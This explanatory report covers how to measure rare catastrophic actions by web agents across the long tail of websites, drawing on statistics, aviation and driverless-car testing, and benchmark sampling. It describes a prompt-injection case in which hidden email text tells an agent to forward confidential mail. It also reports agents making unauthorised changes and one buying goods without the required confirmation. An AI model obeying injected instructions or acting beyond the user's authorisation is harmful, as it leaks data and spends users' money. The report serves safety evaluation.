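# Measuring the worst-case behaviour of web agents across the long tail of websites

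## Web agents, unusual websites and catastrophic actions

A web agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms on them to carry out a user's task. It might look up a figure in a statistical portal, rebook a flight or clear out an inbox. Developers and researchers mostly judge these agents by their success rate, the share of test tasks they complete. The success rate counts all failures equally. An agent scores zero on a task whether it gives up on a confusing form or submits the form with the wrong bank details. Submitting the wrong details may be a catastrophic action, meaning one whose harm is severe and hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending money or disclosing private information.

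Catastrophic actions are rare, which makes them hard to measure, and they may well cluster on the kinds of site that tests leave out.

### From page to action

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, reviewed the papers, documentation and source code of popular agents and found a common cycle of observing, planning and acting. Software around the model collects a screenshot, the page's HTML or its accessibility tree (an abbreviated description of the page that browsers build for screen readers) and puts it into a prompt with the user's goal. The model then outputs the next action, and an automation library performs the click or keystroke in the browser. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as done.

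At each step, *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, gives the test agent's model the task, the page's address, the model's previous action, an accessibility tree with an identifier for every element, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. The model then outputs one of ten types of action, such as a click on a particular element.

The mistakes a web agent can make depend partly on how it reads the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button further down, while one working from the accessibility tree may already have that button in its list. But the tree is built from the site's markup, which is incomplete on many working sites, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025). On those sites, an agent may click on something behind an open dialog or fail to find the control that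 opens a date picker.

A web agent's model acts on the browser through a harness, the code that connects the two. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest on live websites, and divides the harness's work at each step into four stages: parsing the model's reply into the intended action, executing it, reporting what happened, and showing the model what it needs next. Han saw failures at every stage. An early version placed all its clicks at three quarters of their intended coordinates because the programming interface shrank each screenshot before the model saw it. In another case, a click inside an embedded frame worked, but the harness reported "no detectable change" and the model abandoned the action. Han's tasks only involve retrieving information, so an error like this loses a point, but on a payment page it could lead the agent to pay twice.

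Changes to the harness raised Han's official score from 31 to 57 out of 100 with the same model, although results on live sites vary from run to run. A test result therefore measures the model and harness together.

### What can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, through a version history or a copy made beforehand. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email sent to the wrong person fails the last condition once the recipient has it, even if a backup exists. Restoration can also do damage. For example, putting back the old copy of a shared file erases whatever a colleague has written since.

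The copy has to be saved before the action, since a command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to rebuild it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, therefore makes each tool save what an undo would need before the tool runs. It treats a few operations, including sending external mail and executing a payment, as irreversible. An agent on somebody else's website can rarely prepare in this way and has to rely on whatever undo the site provides.

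Some actions can be compensated for but not undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, and classes deleted account archives and completed financial settlements as irreversible. Reversibility is hard to rate. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools that agents can call. Sufi then reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreeing with the draft on 75 and rating 67 as harder to reverse. Anyone who scores the severity of an agent's mistakes will face the same disagreements.

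As a safeguard, developers usually have the agent ask the user before it takes such a step. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an early commercial web agent, asked in 92% of the cases that called for it across 607 test tasks. For a later model, OpenAI reported 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions. Operator has also failed to ask in ordinary use. In February 2025 a reporter in the NZ Herald described asking it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for US$13.19, plus a tip and several fees, without requesting the confirmation it was supposed to.

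### The long tail of websites

The long tail is the very large number of sites that each receive few visits. Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022), in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, measured it with data from several hundred million users of Google's Chrome browser. On Windows, six sites accounted for a quarter of all page loads, the top 100 for just under 40%, the top 10,000 for around 70% and the top million for over 95%. They found no natural cutoff between the most visited sites and the tail, so any boundary is a convention. Much of the tail is also local. Over half of the sites that rank in the top thousand in at least one country fall outside the top 10,000 in every other country.

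Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*, fitted a curve to traffic estimates for about 250,000 domains and found that a site's visits are roughly proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.19. On that fit, the domain at rank one million gets about 30,000 visits a month, and about 3,000 of the 354 million registered domains get half of all visits. The 3,000 figure is uncertain because it depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. Xavier's most cautious estimate is about 60,000 domains.

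What counts as a typical website depends on the weighting. A few thousand sites dominate if sites are weighted by visits, but nearly all of them are in the long tail if each counts equally. An agent that browsed as people do would load about three pages in ten from outside the top 10,000 sites. Agents may well visit these less popular sites more often than people do, if users tend to give them errands that involve a town's parking portal or a small clinic's booking form.

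### Three sources of severe failure

OpenAI's account of Operator divides risks into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile websites. Harmful requests are a separate subject. Hostile websites are worth splitting into two groups, because a site built to mislead its visitors works differently from a page that contains instructions for the agent.

Agents can cause harm by mistake, without an adversary. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 prompts that resembled expected use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, though they look mundane: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order. The missing markup and lost clicks described above add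 to this risk on unfamiliar pages.

The second source is an interface designed to mislead, which designers call a dark pattern. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, require a dark pattern to be deceptive, intentional and embedded in the site's own interface. This excludes clumsy design, which is unintentional, and threats from outside the site, such as phishing. They give the example of a flower shop that pre-selects the most expensive bouquet and premium shipping, so a customer who doesn't change the selections pays for both. Ersoy and colleagues describe a pop-up with a tiny "x" to close it and a large blue button for a free trial that later charges the user's card. *Don't Click That* (2026) argues that agents tend to treat such elements as neutral controls and do not consider that the designer may be hostile. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, dark patterns steered most agents to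 the designer's outcome in over two thirds of tasks, compared with 31% for people. On copies of the generated pages without the pattern, the agents never reached that outcome.

Estimates of how often an agent would meet a dark pattern vary with the survey and the sites it covers. *Don't Click That* cites a 2019 survey that found dark patterns on 11% of shopping sites. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and its foreign counterparts, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps examined.

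Prompt injection, the third source, is text placed in a page to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a user who asks an agent to reply to meeting requests. One email contains white text on a white background, invisible to the user, telling the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database can keep commands separate from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. He therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fully fix the vulnerability. The possible harm depends on what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT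 Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money, and editing or deleting files in the cloud.

Deception and injection are becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, with a plausible business email in place of a blunt command to ignore the user. For measurement, it is more useful to distinguish pages that exist regardless of agents from pages written with agents in mind. A tester can sample pages that exist regardless of agents and estimate how often they cause trouble. But an attacker who writes a page that works on agents can put it in front of as many of them as possible, so a frequency measured last month may no longer apply.

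### Four ways to report harm

A scenario is one test situation, made of a task, a site and the state the site is in. Let D be a distribution over scenarios, that is, a statement of how often each would come up. Draw a scenario from D, let the agent run, and give the run a harm C. C varies because scenarios differ, and also because the same agent may act differently the second time. An evaluator can then report any of four numbers:

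- The mean harm, E[C]: what does a run cost on average?
- The exceedance probability, P(C ≥ c): how often does a run do harm of at least c?
- The conditional value at risk, or CVaR: how bad are the worst runs, on average, if "worst" means a stated fraction such as 1%?
- The maximum over a set of sites: what is the worst thing that happened on any of these sites?

CVaR comes from finance. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model workflows as the average return in the worst fraction of runs. When measuring harm, the worst runs are those with the highest C. CVaR at level α is then (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du, where q(u) is the harm threshold above which the worst fraction u of runs lie. For a finite list of equally weighted runs, this is the average harm of the worst fraction α.

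In a hypothetical example, two agents each attempt 10,000 tasks, every task on a different site, and each completes 9,000. Agent A's 1,000 failures are all harmless. So are 995 of Agent B's, but in each of the other five it empties an account holding $10,000. Agent B's total harm is $50,000, a mean of $5 per run. Five of its 10,000 runs cause at least $1,000 of harm, so the exceedance probability at that threshold is 0.05%. The worst 1% is 100 runs, which average $500 of harm, so the CVaR is $500. The maximum is $10,000. The last column of the table assumes instead that each of Agent A's failures wastes $50.

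| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A, if each failure costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mean harm | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| P(C ≥ $1,000) | 0 | 0.05% | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $0 | $500 | $50 |
| Maximum | $0 | $10,000 | $50 |

The success rate does not distinguish the agents. All four measures of harm distinguish A from B if A's failures cost nothing, but real failures rarely cost nothing. If each of A's failures costs $50, the two agents have the same mean cost. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) explains more generally that when nearly all runs cost nothing, the mean is roughly the probability of the rare failure times its cost, here 0.0005 × $10,000, which can be small however large the cost is.

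The other measures can also hide the difference, depending on their settings. Lowering the threshold from $1,000 to $50 makes Agent A look far worse, at 10% against 0.05% for Agent B. With CVaR over the worst 10% of runs, the agents tie again at $50. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) pairs CVaR with the older value at risk, which is the smallest harm within the worst fraction of runs. At the 1% level, Agent B's value at risk is $0, because 99.95% of its runs do no harm. The maximum has no such setting, but it would be $10,000 whether Agent B had emptied one account or fifty. It also covers only the sites in the test set, and a test on 500 of these tasks, picked at random, would miss all five losses about 77% of the time.

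Which measure matters depends on who bears the loss. A company that runs the agent a million times and reimburses its customers can budget an average of $5 a run. That average doesn't reflect the losses of the 500 people whose accounts the agent empties, and if the harm were a leaked medical record, reimbursement would not restore their privacy. Comparing leaked records with stolen money also requires a common severity scale. The mean and CVaR need a scale on which twice the score means twice the harm, while an exceedance probability or a maximum only needs outcomes ranked from mild to severe.

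Real agents with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checked every change they made against what the user had authorised. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the user's goal at almost the same rate, 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Across all models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also included such a change. That figure falls to 4.1% when ambiguous requests are excluded, because the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question on those requests as a violation. An unauthorised change breaches the user's permission but may not harm anyone.

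The invented example took D as given. Real evaluators have to pick websites from some list, called the sampling frame, and a CVaR computed on forty popular sites describes only those forty. Anyone deciding whether to release an agent, or whether to let it spend money and send mail without asking, therefore needs to know which websites evaluations sample and which measurements should change the decision.

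## How much testing it takes to bound a rare failure

The hypothetical Agent B, which empties an account in one run out of 2,000, would complete 1,000 test tasks without a catastrophic action about 61% of the time. A test with no failures therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero. For the rarest failures, that limit stays high even after a lot of testing.

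### The upper limit after a clean test

Let p be the probability that a run ends in a catastrophic action, and assume for now that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

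| Clean runs (n) | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.002996% | 0.003% |

An agent whose true rate is above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit to 0.47%. The tester also has to report every attempt. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, so a developer who runs the whole test ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

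Setting a loose upper bound on a failure rate takes few tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned control policies, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show at 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to benchmarks of harmful prompts for language models. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of seeing none below 5%, and seven of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined have at least that many. But if the rate is one in 10,000, a test using even the largest benchmark, with 2,100 prompts, would find no harmful answers 81% of the time.

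The same formula applies to permissions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent take a type of action unattended after ten clean approvals from a human reviewer. After ten clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. Because the count restarts whenever the reviewer rejects an action, that limit describes how often the agent fails under review, but the operator needs to know how often it will fail without a reviewer.

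### Repeated runs on one site

A tester learns less from ten runs on one site than from one run on each of ten sites. If a clinic's booking page lacks the markup for its date picker, or a shop pre-selects an expensive extra, the agent meets the same problem on every visit. An agent that gets through the first run safely will probably get through the other nine, and the tester learns little from those nine about untested sites.

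Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same site are no more alike than runs on different sites, and 1 if every run on a site has the same outcome. For n sites with m runs each, the effective sample size is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent runs that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely. With 300 sites and 10 runs on each, the tester has 3,000 runs on paper:

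| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% |

Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the zero-failure formula gives only a rough estimate, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate. For ρ = 0.5, the limit under that model is about 0.34%. The rough estimate was too high here, but the limit is still more than three times what 3,000 independent runs would give. A tester who can do 3,000 runs does better to run each on a different site, if that many are available. Even then the sites may not be independent, since many small shops can share the same software and checkout page.

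Developers rarely publish what a reader would need to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each. According to the report, four prompts produced a harmful response, and one of them did so about half the time. But the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user sending these prompts would receive a harmful response.

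### From one task to a million

If an agent has an independent probability p of taking a catastrophic action on each of N tasks, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the expected number is Np. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of a 0.5% limit on failures per action. An agent at that limit would be expected to fail five times in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

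An agent with 100,000 clean runs could still take a catastrophic action on 0.003% of tasks. At that rate, a user who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 3% chance of seeing at least one such action, and a company that runs it on ten million tasks should expect about 300. A rate that looks acceptable to one customer may therefore be unacceptable to the developer.

Combining the two formulas shows that after n clean runs, we still can't rule out a failure rate high enough to give the next n tasks a 95% chance of including a failure. That is the pessimistic end of the range. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) instead made a single prediction for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability of another t failure-free hours is, by their formula, t₀/(t₀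 + t). The program therefore has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing.

The expected number of failures is Np even if failures come in clusters, but the formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes they are independent. If a popular site changes its checkout page and every copy of the agent misreads the new one, there could be thousands of failures in one afternoon after a month with none.

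### Why the average loss misleads

The calculations so far treat all catastrophic actions alike. Averaging their costs can give a misleading estimate of harm. Agent B's mean harm is $5 per run, but the mean measured on a sample of 500 of its tasks will be either $0, if the sample contains no losses, or at least $20.

The estimate gets worse if losses vary widely in size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, losses become rarer only slowly as their size increases. Suppose losses of at least $100 occur in one run per 1,000, losses of at least $1,000 in one per 10,000, and so on. Then each tenfold range of losses, such as $100 to $1,000, adds about $0.23 per run to the mean. A test of 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of including a loss of $100,000 or more, so its average will nearly always leave out the contribution of those losses. The average is usually too low, and it jumps when a very large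 loss occurs.

With no ceiling on losses, the true mean in this example is infinite. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, make the general point that sampling cannot bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an undetectably rare event can do unlimited harm. With a spending cap of $200 per task, however, 1,000 runs with no losses would limit the expected loss from spending to about 0.3% of $200, or $0.60 per run. The same calculation isn't possible for a leaked medical record, because the harm has no comparable cap.

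### Failure types that testing has not found

A developer can often fix a failure after seeing it, so the chance of meeting a new type of failure matters too. Developers can estimate that chance with the Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Ecologists can use it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't seen.

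The share of runs whose failure type appears exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure. If 1,000 runs produce 30 failures, and eight of those are the only examples of their type, the estimate is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. The reasoning is that any of the 1,000 runs can be treated as the next run after the other 999. It would then show a new type of failure only if it were one of the eight runs whose failure type appears in no other run.

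A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops when it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues therefore derived an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on records of 5,001 sessions of people using coding agents. A language model described the failures, and software grouped them into 538 types. At the start, when every type was new, the chance that a session would show a new type was about 15%. That chance fell slowly, and on average the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that it was below 10%.

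Those are coding agents, and web agents may have more or fewer types of failure. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the types. If every failure counts as unique, the estimated chance of a new type never falls. A broad category such as "wrong form entry" could make it fall quickly without making anyone safer. The estimate also doesn't reflect severity, since a mislabelled email and an emptied account each count as one type. If a test finds no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, so the tester has to use the 3/n limit instead.

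### Lessons from aircraft and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by their rule, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing before giving even odds to a billion more.

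Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated test times for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy of the system would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

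Littlewood and Strigini also examined a possible shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They explain that progress slows because frequent bugs show up first, so those that remain are rare and removing one barely changes the failure rate. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch a web agent after each bad run can expect the same slowdown.

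A developer can run thousands of copies of a web agent at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an aircraft system. Few people would demand that a shopping assistant's failure rate be as low as one in a billion. Limiting the rate to one in a million tasks takes about three million runs without a failure, which a large developer could plausibly pay for. Finding or building enough different sites to keep those runs close to independent would be much harder.

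The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Using the zero-failure formula, Kalra and Paddock found that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

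That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If driverless cars really are 20% safer than people, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Similarly, if a new model and its predecessor both fail occasionally, a developer needs far more data to show that the new one makes 20% fewer catastrophic errors than to show that its error rate is below some limit.

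In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a safety-engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. Bishop read about a million off RAND's graph, and Kalra and Paddock give 1.6 million for reported crashes. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal, so a low crash rate is decent evidence of a low death rate.

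Testers of web agents could similarly count unauthorised changes, which some models make in over a fifth of runs. This method depends on how consistently small errors lead to catastrophic ones. Cars have physical protections that keep this relationship fairly stable. There is less reason to expect a stable relationship in web agents, because a developer could train away common errors, such as changing the wrong label, without affecting the rare ones.

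### Can evidence about design replace testing?

RAND's calculation uses only the miles a car has driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that this is unrealistic because engineers have reasons to trust a design before it reaches the road. Their method lets an assessor state a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. It then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement and updates it with the test results.

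RAND's method requires the car to drive 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence, the car needs 69 million miles, but with 10% it needs 476 million.

In the same calculation for a web agent, the number of test runs needed depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. Suppose a developer wants to show a rate below one catastrophic action in 100,000 tasks, and designed the agent for a rate 100 times lower. Without prior evidence, this takes about 300,000 clean runs. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the agent meets its design goal, it takes about 75,000, and at 10% it takes about 520,000. At roughly 50%, it takes as many runs as it would without prior evidence. At 95%, no testing is necessary because the assessor already has the required confidence.

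One possible source of 90% confidence is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successful products out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%. But an earlier agent counts as a success only if it achieved the very low failure rate, and establishing that is the same problem again. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of software. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of methods for automated driving, found still no standard way to turn experience with earlier vehicles into a prior.

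Engineers can also inspect the design, though this is harder for a learned system. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the machine-learned parts of a driverless car correct. They place more hope in simple safety mechanisms outside those parts, such as a monitor that stops the car. A web agent can have similar mechanisms, such as ordinary code that blocks every payment above $200, which an engineer can check in the conventional way. But Operator's habit of asking before risky steps needs testing like any other behaviour, because the model learned it and sometimes fails to ask.

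Ordinary code can only block what it can detect, though. It can stop a payment made with a known card, but it may not detect that a button labelled "Continue" deletes an account, or that the text in a comment box is confidential. Design evidence therefore seems strong for some catastrophic actions, mainly those that pass through a narrow channel the developer controls, and weak for the rest.

Updates weaken the evidence further. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version's 69 million miles count in full toward a new version of the car only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe. With 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires some new road testing for each software version. Developers of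 web agents replace models often, and a change to the harness alone nearly doubled Han's score, so 99% confidence that an update did no harm would be hard to justify.

One of Zhao's co-authors was similarly cautious in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, writing that "strong claims remain hard to prove" and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Prior evidence probably reduces the testing a learned agent needs by a useful amount where conventional code limits the damage, but not by much elsewhere. Targeted sampling, which looks for failures where they are most likely, can also reduce the number of runs.

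Neither approach removes the need to test on the right websites. Zhao and colleagues treat a move to a new city like a new version of the car, and count the old miles in full only if the assessor is certain that the new roads are no more dangerous. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to actual use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on harm in use, however many runs it includes. The failures could all be on sites that make up most of what users visit but are almost absent from the test.

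## How benchmarks choose their websites

Most benchmarks for web agents use either a handful of copied websites or 15 to 200 popular live ones. Their makers rarely draw the sites at random from any list, so readers can only guess how far a result applies to other sites.

### Copied sites and popular sites

The best-known benchmark with copied sites is WebArena. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it consists of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, plus a map service, all of which testers run on their own machines. VisualWebArena adds tasks that require the agent to interpret images. An agent can delete a project or place an order on a copy without harming anyone, so safety benchmarks often use copies too. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) counts four simulated sites in SafeArena, three in ST-WebAgentBench and 40 in BrowserART.

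WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, including Amazon, Google Maps, Wikipedia and ESPN (*WAREX*, 2025). In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) criticise it for being easy as well as narrow. They wrote a simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. About half of the tasks are therefore weak tests of how an agent handles even those 15 sites.

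*Mind2Web* (2023) covers 137 real websites in 31 categories, but the agent works on saved pages. It can only follow the path a human annotator recorded, so it can't go to the wrong part of a site and do damage there. Xue and colleagues built a live successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. They kept 167 of the original tasks, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and rewrote another 24. They took 34 more from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones for high-traffic sites. They also removed sites with strong bot protection.

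Zheng and colleagues' WebGuard dataset covers 193 live sites. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, such as posting a review or deleting an account, and rated the risk of each action. An AI model then has to predict the rating from the page, without taking the action. Fifteen of the sites come from the long tail, but they account for only 143 of the 4,939 actions, about 3%.

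Two benchmarks use a wider or more complex range of live sites. *WebRetriever* (2026) has 1,550 tasks on over 800 sites. Its makers took the 30 sites with the most traffic in each of eight sectors, at most 240 in total, and added specialist sites from research directories. *CAP* (2026) has 420 tasks that can each involve up to 14 websites. Its makers carried out every task by hand on the live sites before including it.

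| Benchmark | Sites | How its makers chose them | Live or copied | Logged in? | Can the agent do something irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 4, plus a map | One site of each common type | Copied | Yes | Yes, on the copy |
| VisualWebArena | 3 | Similar types, with images | Copied | Yes | Yes, on the copy |
| SafeArena | 4 | Similar types to WebArena | Copied | Yes | Yes, on the copy |
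| ST-WebAgentBench | 3 | Business software | Copied | Yes | Yes, on the copy |
| WebVoyager | 15 | Well-known sites | Live | Rarely | Rarely: most tasks look up information |
| *Mind2Web* | 137 | Popular sites in 31 categories | Saved pages | Rarely | No |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 | Popular sites without strong bot protection | Live | Rarely | Rarely: most tasks look up information |
| WebGuard | 193 | Sites with actions that change something | Live | Sometimes | No: the model only rates actions |
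| *WebRetriever* | Over 800 | Top sites by traffic in eight sectors, plus specialist sites | Live | Unclear | Unclear |

In this table, the benchmarks that clearly let an agent finish an irreversible action have at most five sites each.

A few projects do sample less popular sites. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, started with a million sites from the ranking published by Common Crawl, a foundation that archives much of the web. A language model read each site's address and either wrote a task for the site or rejected it as unsuitable. It rejected 85%, which left 150,000. For *WebWorld* (2026), only 15.7% of the original addresses passed a check that the site was reachable. A language model later scored the remaining sites on qualities such as accessibility and engineering, and the researchers discarded any that scored below average.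 Both projects aimed to collect training data, not to measure safety.

*BaRA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that collect text and images. Of its 50 real sites, 26 rank between 200,000 and 800,000 in Tranco, a list of popular domains that researchers often use. But it includes only English-language sites that have no login or subscription wall and allow automated visitors.

These filters suit the projects' purposes, but a safety test that copied them would exclude many of the sites it most needs to cover. Filtering for engineering quality removes the pages with missing markup on which agents click the wrong thing, and screening out unsuitable content probably removes many hostile sites.

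### Three ways to weight websites

A tester who wanted a representative sample would first have to decide what it should represent. Let pᵢ be the probability that a run on site i ends in a catastrophic action. An overall failure rate is a weighted average of these probabilities, Σ wᵢpᵢ, and the right weights depend on the question:

- **Every site counts equally.** How often would the agent fail on a website picked at random?
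- **Sites count by visits.** How often will the agent fail in actual use? The visits should be the agent's own, not those of people browsing.
- **Sites count by visits and potential harm.** How much will the failures cost? If vᵢ is a site's share of runs and hᵢ is the loss from a failure there, the expected loss per run is Σ vᵢpᵢhᵢ.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose that an agent's websites fall into three groups, with these invented figures:

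| | Share of sites | Share of runs | Failure rate | Loss per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular sites | 1% | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | $100 |
| Ordinary small sites | 98% | 28% | 1 in 10,000 | $10 |
| Small banks and payroll portals | 1% | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |

The agent fails about once in 9,300 runs with equal weights and about once in 18,000 when the sites are weighted by visits. The expected loss is 20 cents per run, nearly all of it from the banks and payroll portals, which get 2% of the runs. A perfectly accurate test on the popular sites would show one failure in 100,000 runs and an expected loss of a tenth of a cent per run, which is too low by a factor of 200.

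Someone deciding whether to release the agent mostly needs the estimates weighted by visits and by harm. Equal weighting is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much of the web is unsafe for the agent, for example to decide whether it should visit unfamiliar sites. Harm weights are the hardest to obtain. Risk ratings like those in WebGuard could be a starting point, because they show which sites have buttons with serious consequences, but they don't measure how large the loss would be.

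### How web security researchers sample sites

Website security researchers have the same problem, because they can't run a slow analysis on millions of sites. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026), from the German information security research centre CISPA, measured how much the choice of sites affects a study's results.

A review of papers from six leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 found 107 that sampled websites. Of these, 87 simply took the top of a list, such as the 10,000 most popular domains, and only seven used a plain random sample.

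Zhang and colleagues then measured two sets of sites in full, so that they could compare any smaller sample with the result for the whole set. They crawled the top 500,000 domains in Tranco, visiting up to 250 pages on each, and examined archived responses from 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl. (A host is a full site name, so one domain can have several.) They checked the Tranco sites for flaws that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, incorrect security settings in the headers that accompany a page, and faulty encryption certificates. In the archived responses, they could check only the headers.

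About 39% of the Tranco domains had at least one problem. Estimates from random samples of the list were typically off by 0.24 percentage points. Estimates from the top of the list were typically off by 2.6 points, and by 8.7 at worst. Within shorter lists, such as the top 20,000, the worst error from taking the top sites was 10.6 points.

Adding more sites from the top of the ranking doesn't reliably make the estimate more accurate. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, 39.3% of the top 10,000 domains have a problem, which happens to be very close to the figure for the whole list, but the figure for the top 200,000 is 41.7%. Expanding the sample from 10,000 to 200,000 domains would make the estimate less accurate, because the rate first rises and then falls down the ranking. Combining the top sites with a random sample of the others didn't fix this either, because much of the random sample went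 towards correcting the error that the top sites had introduced.

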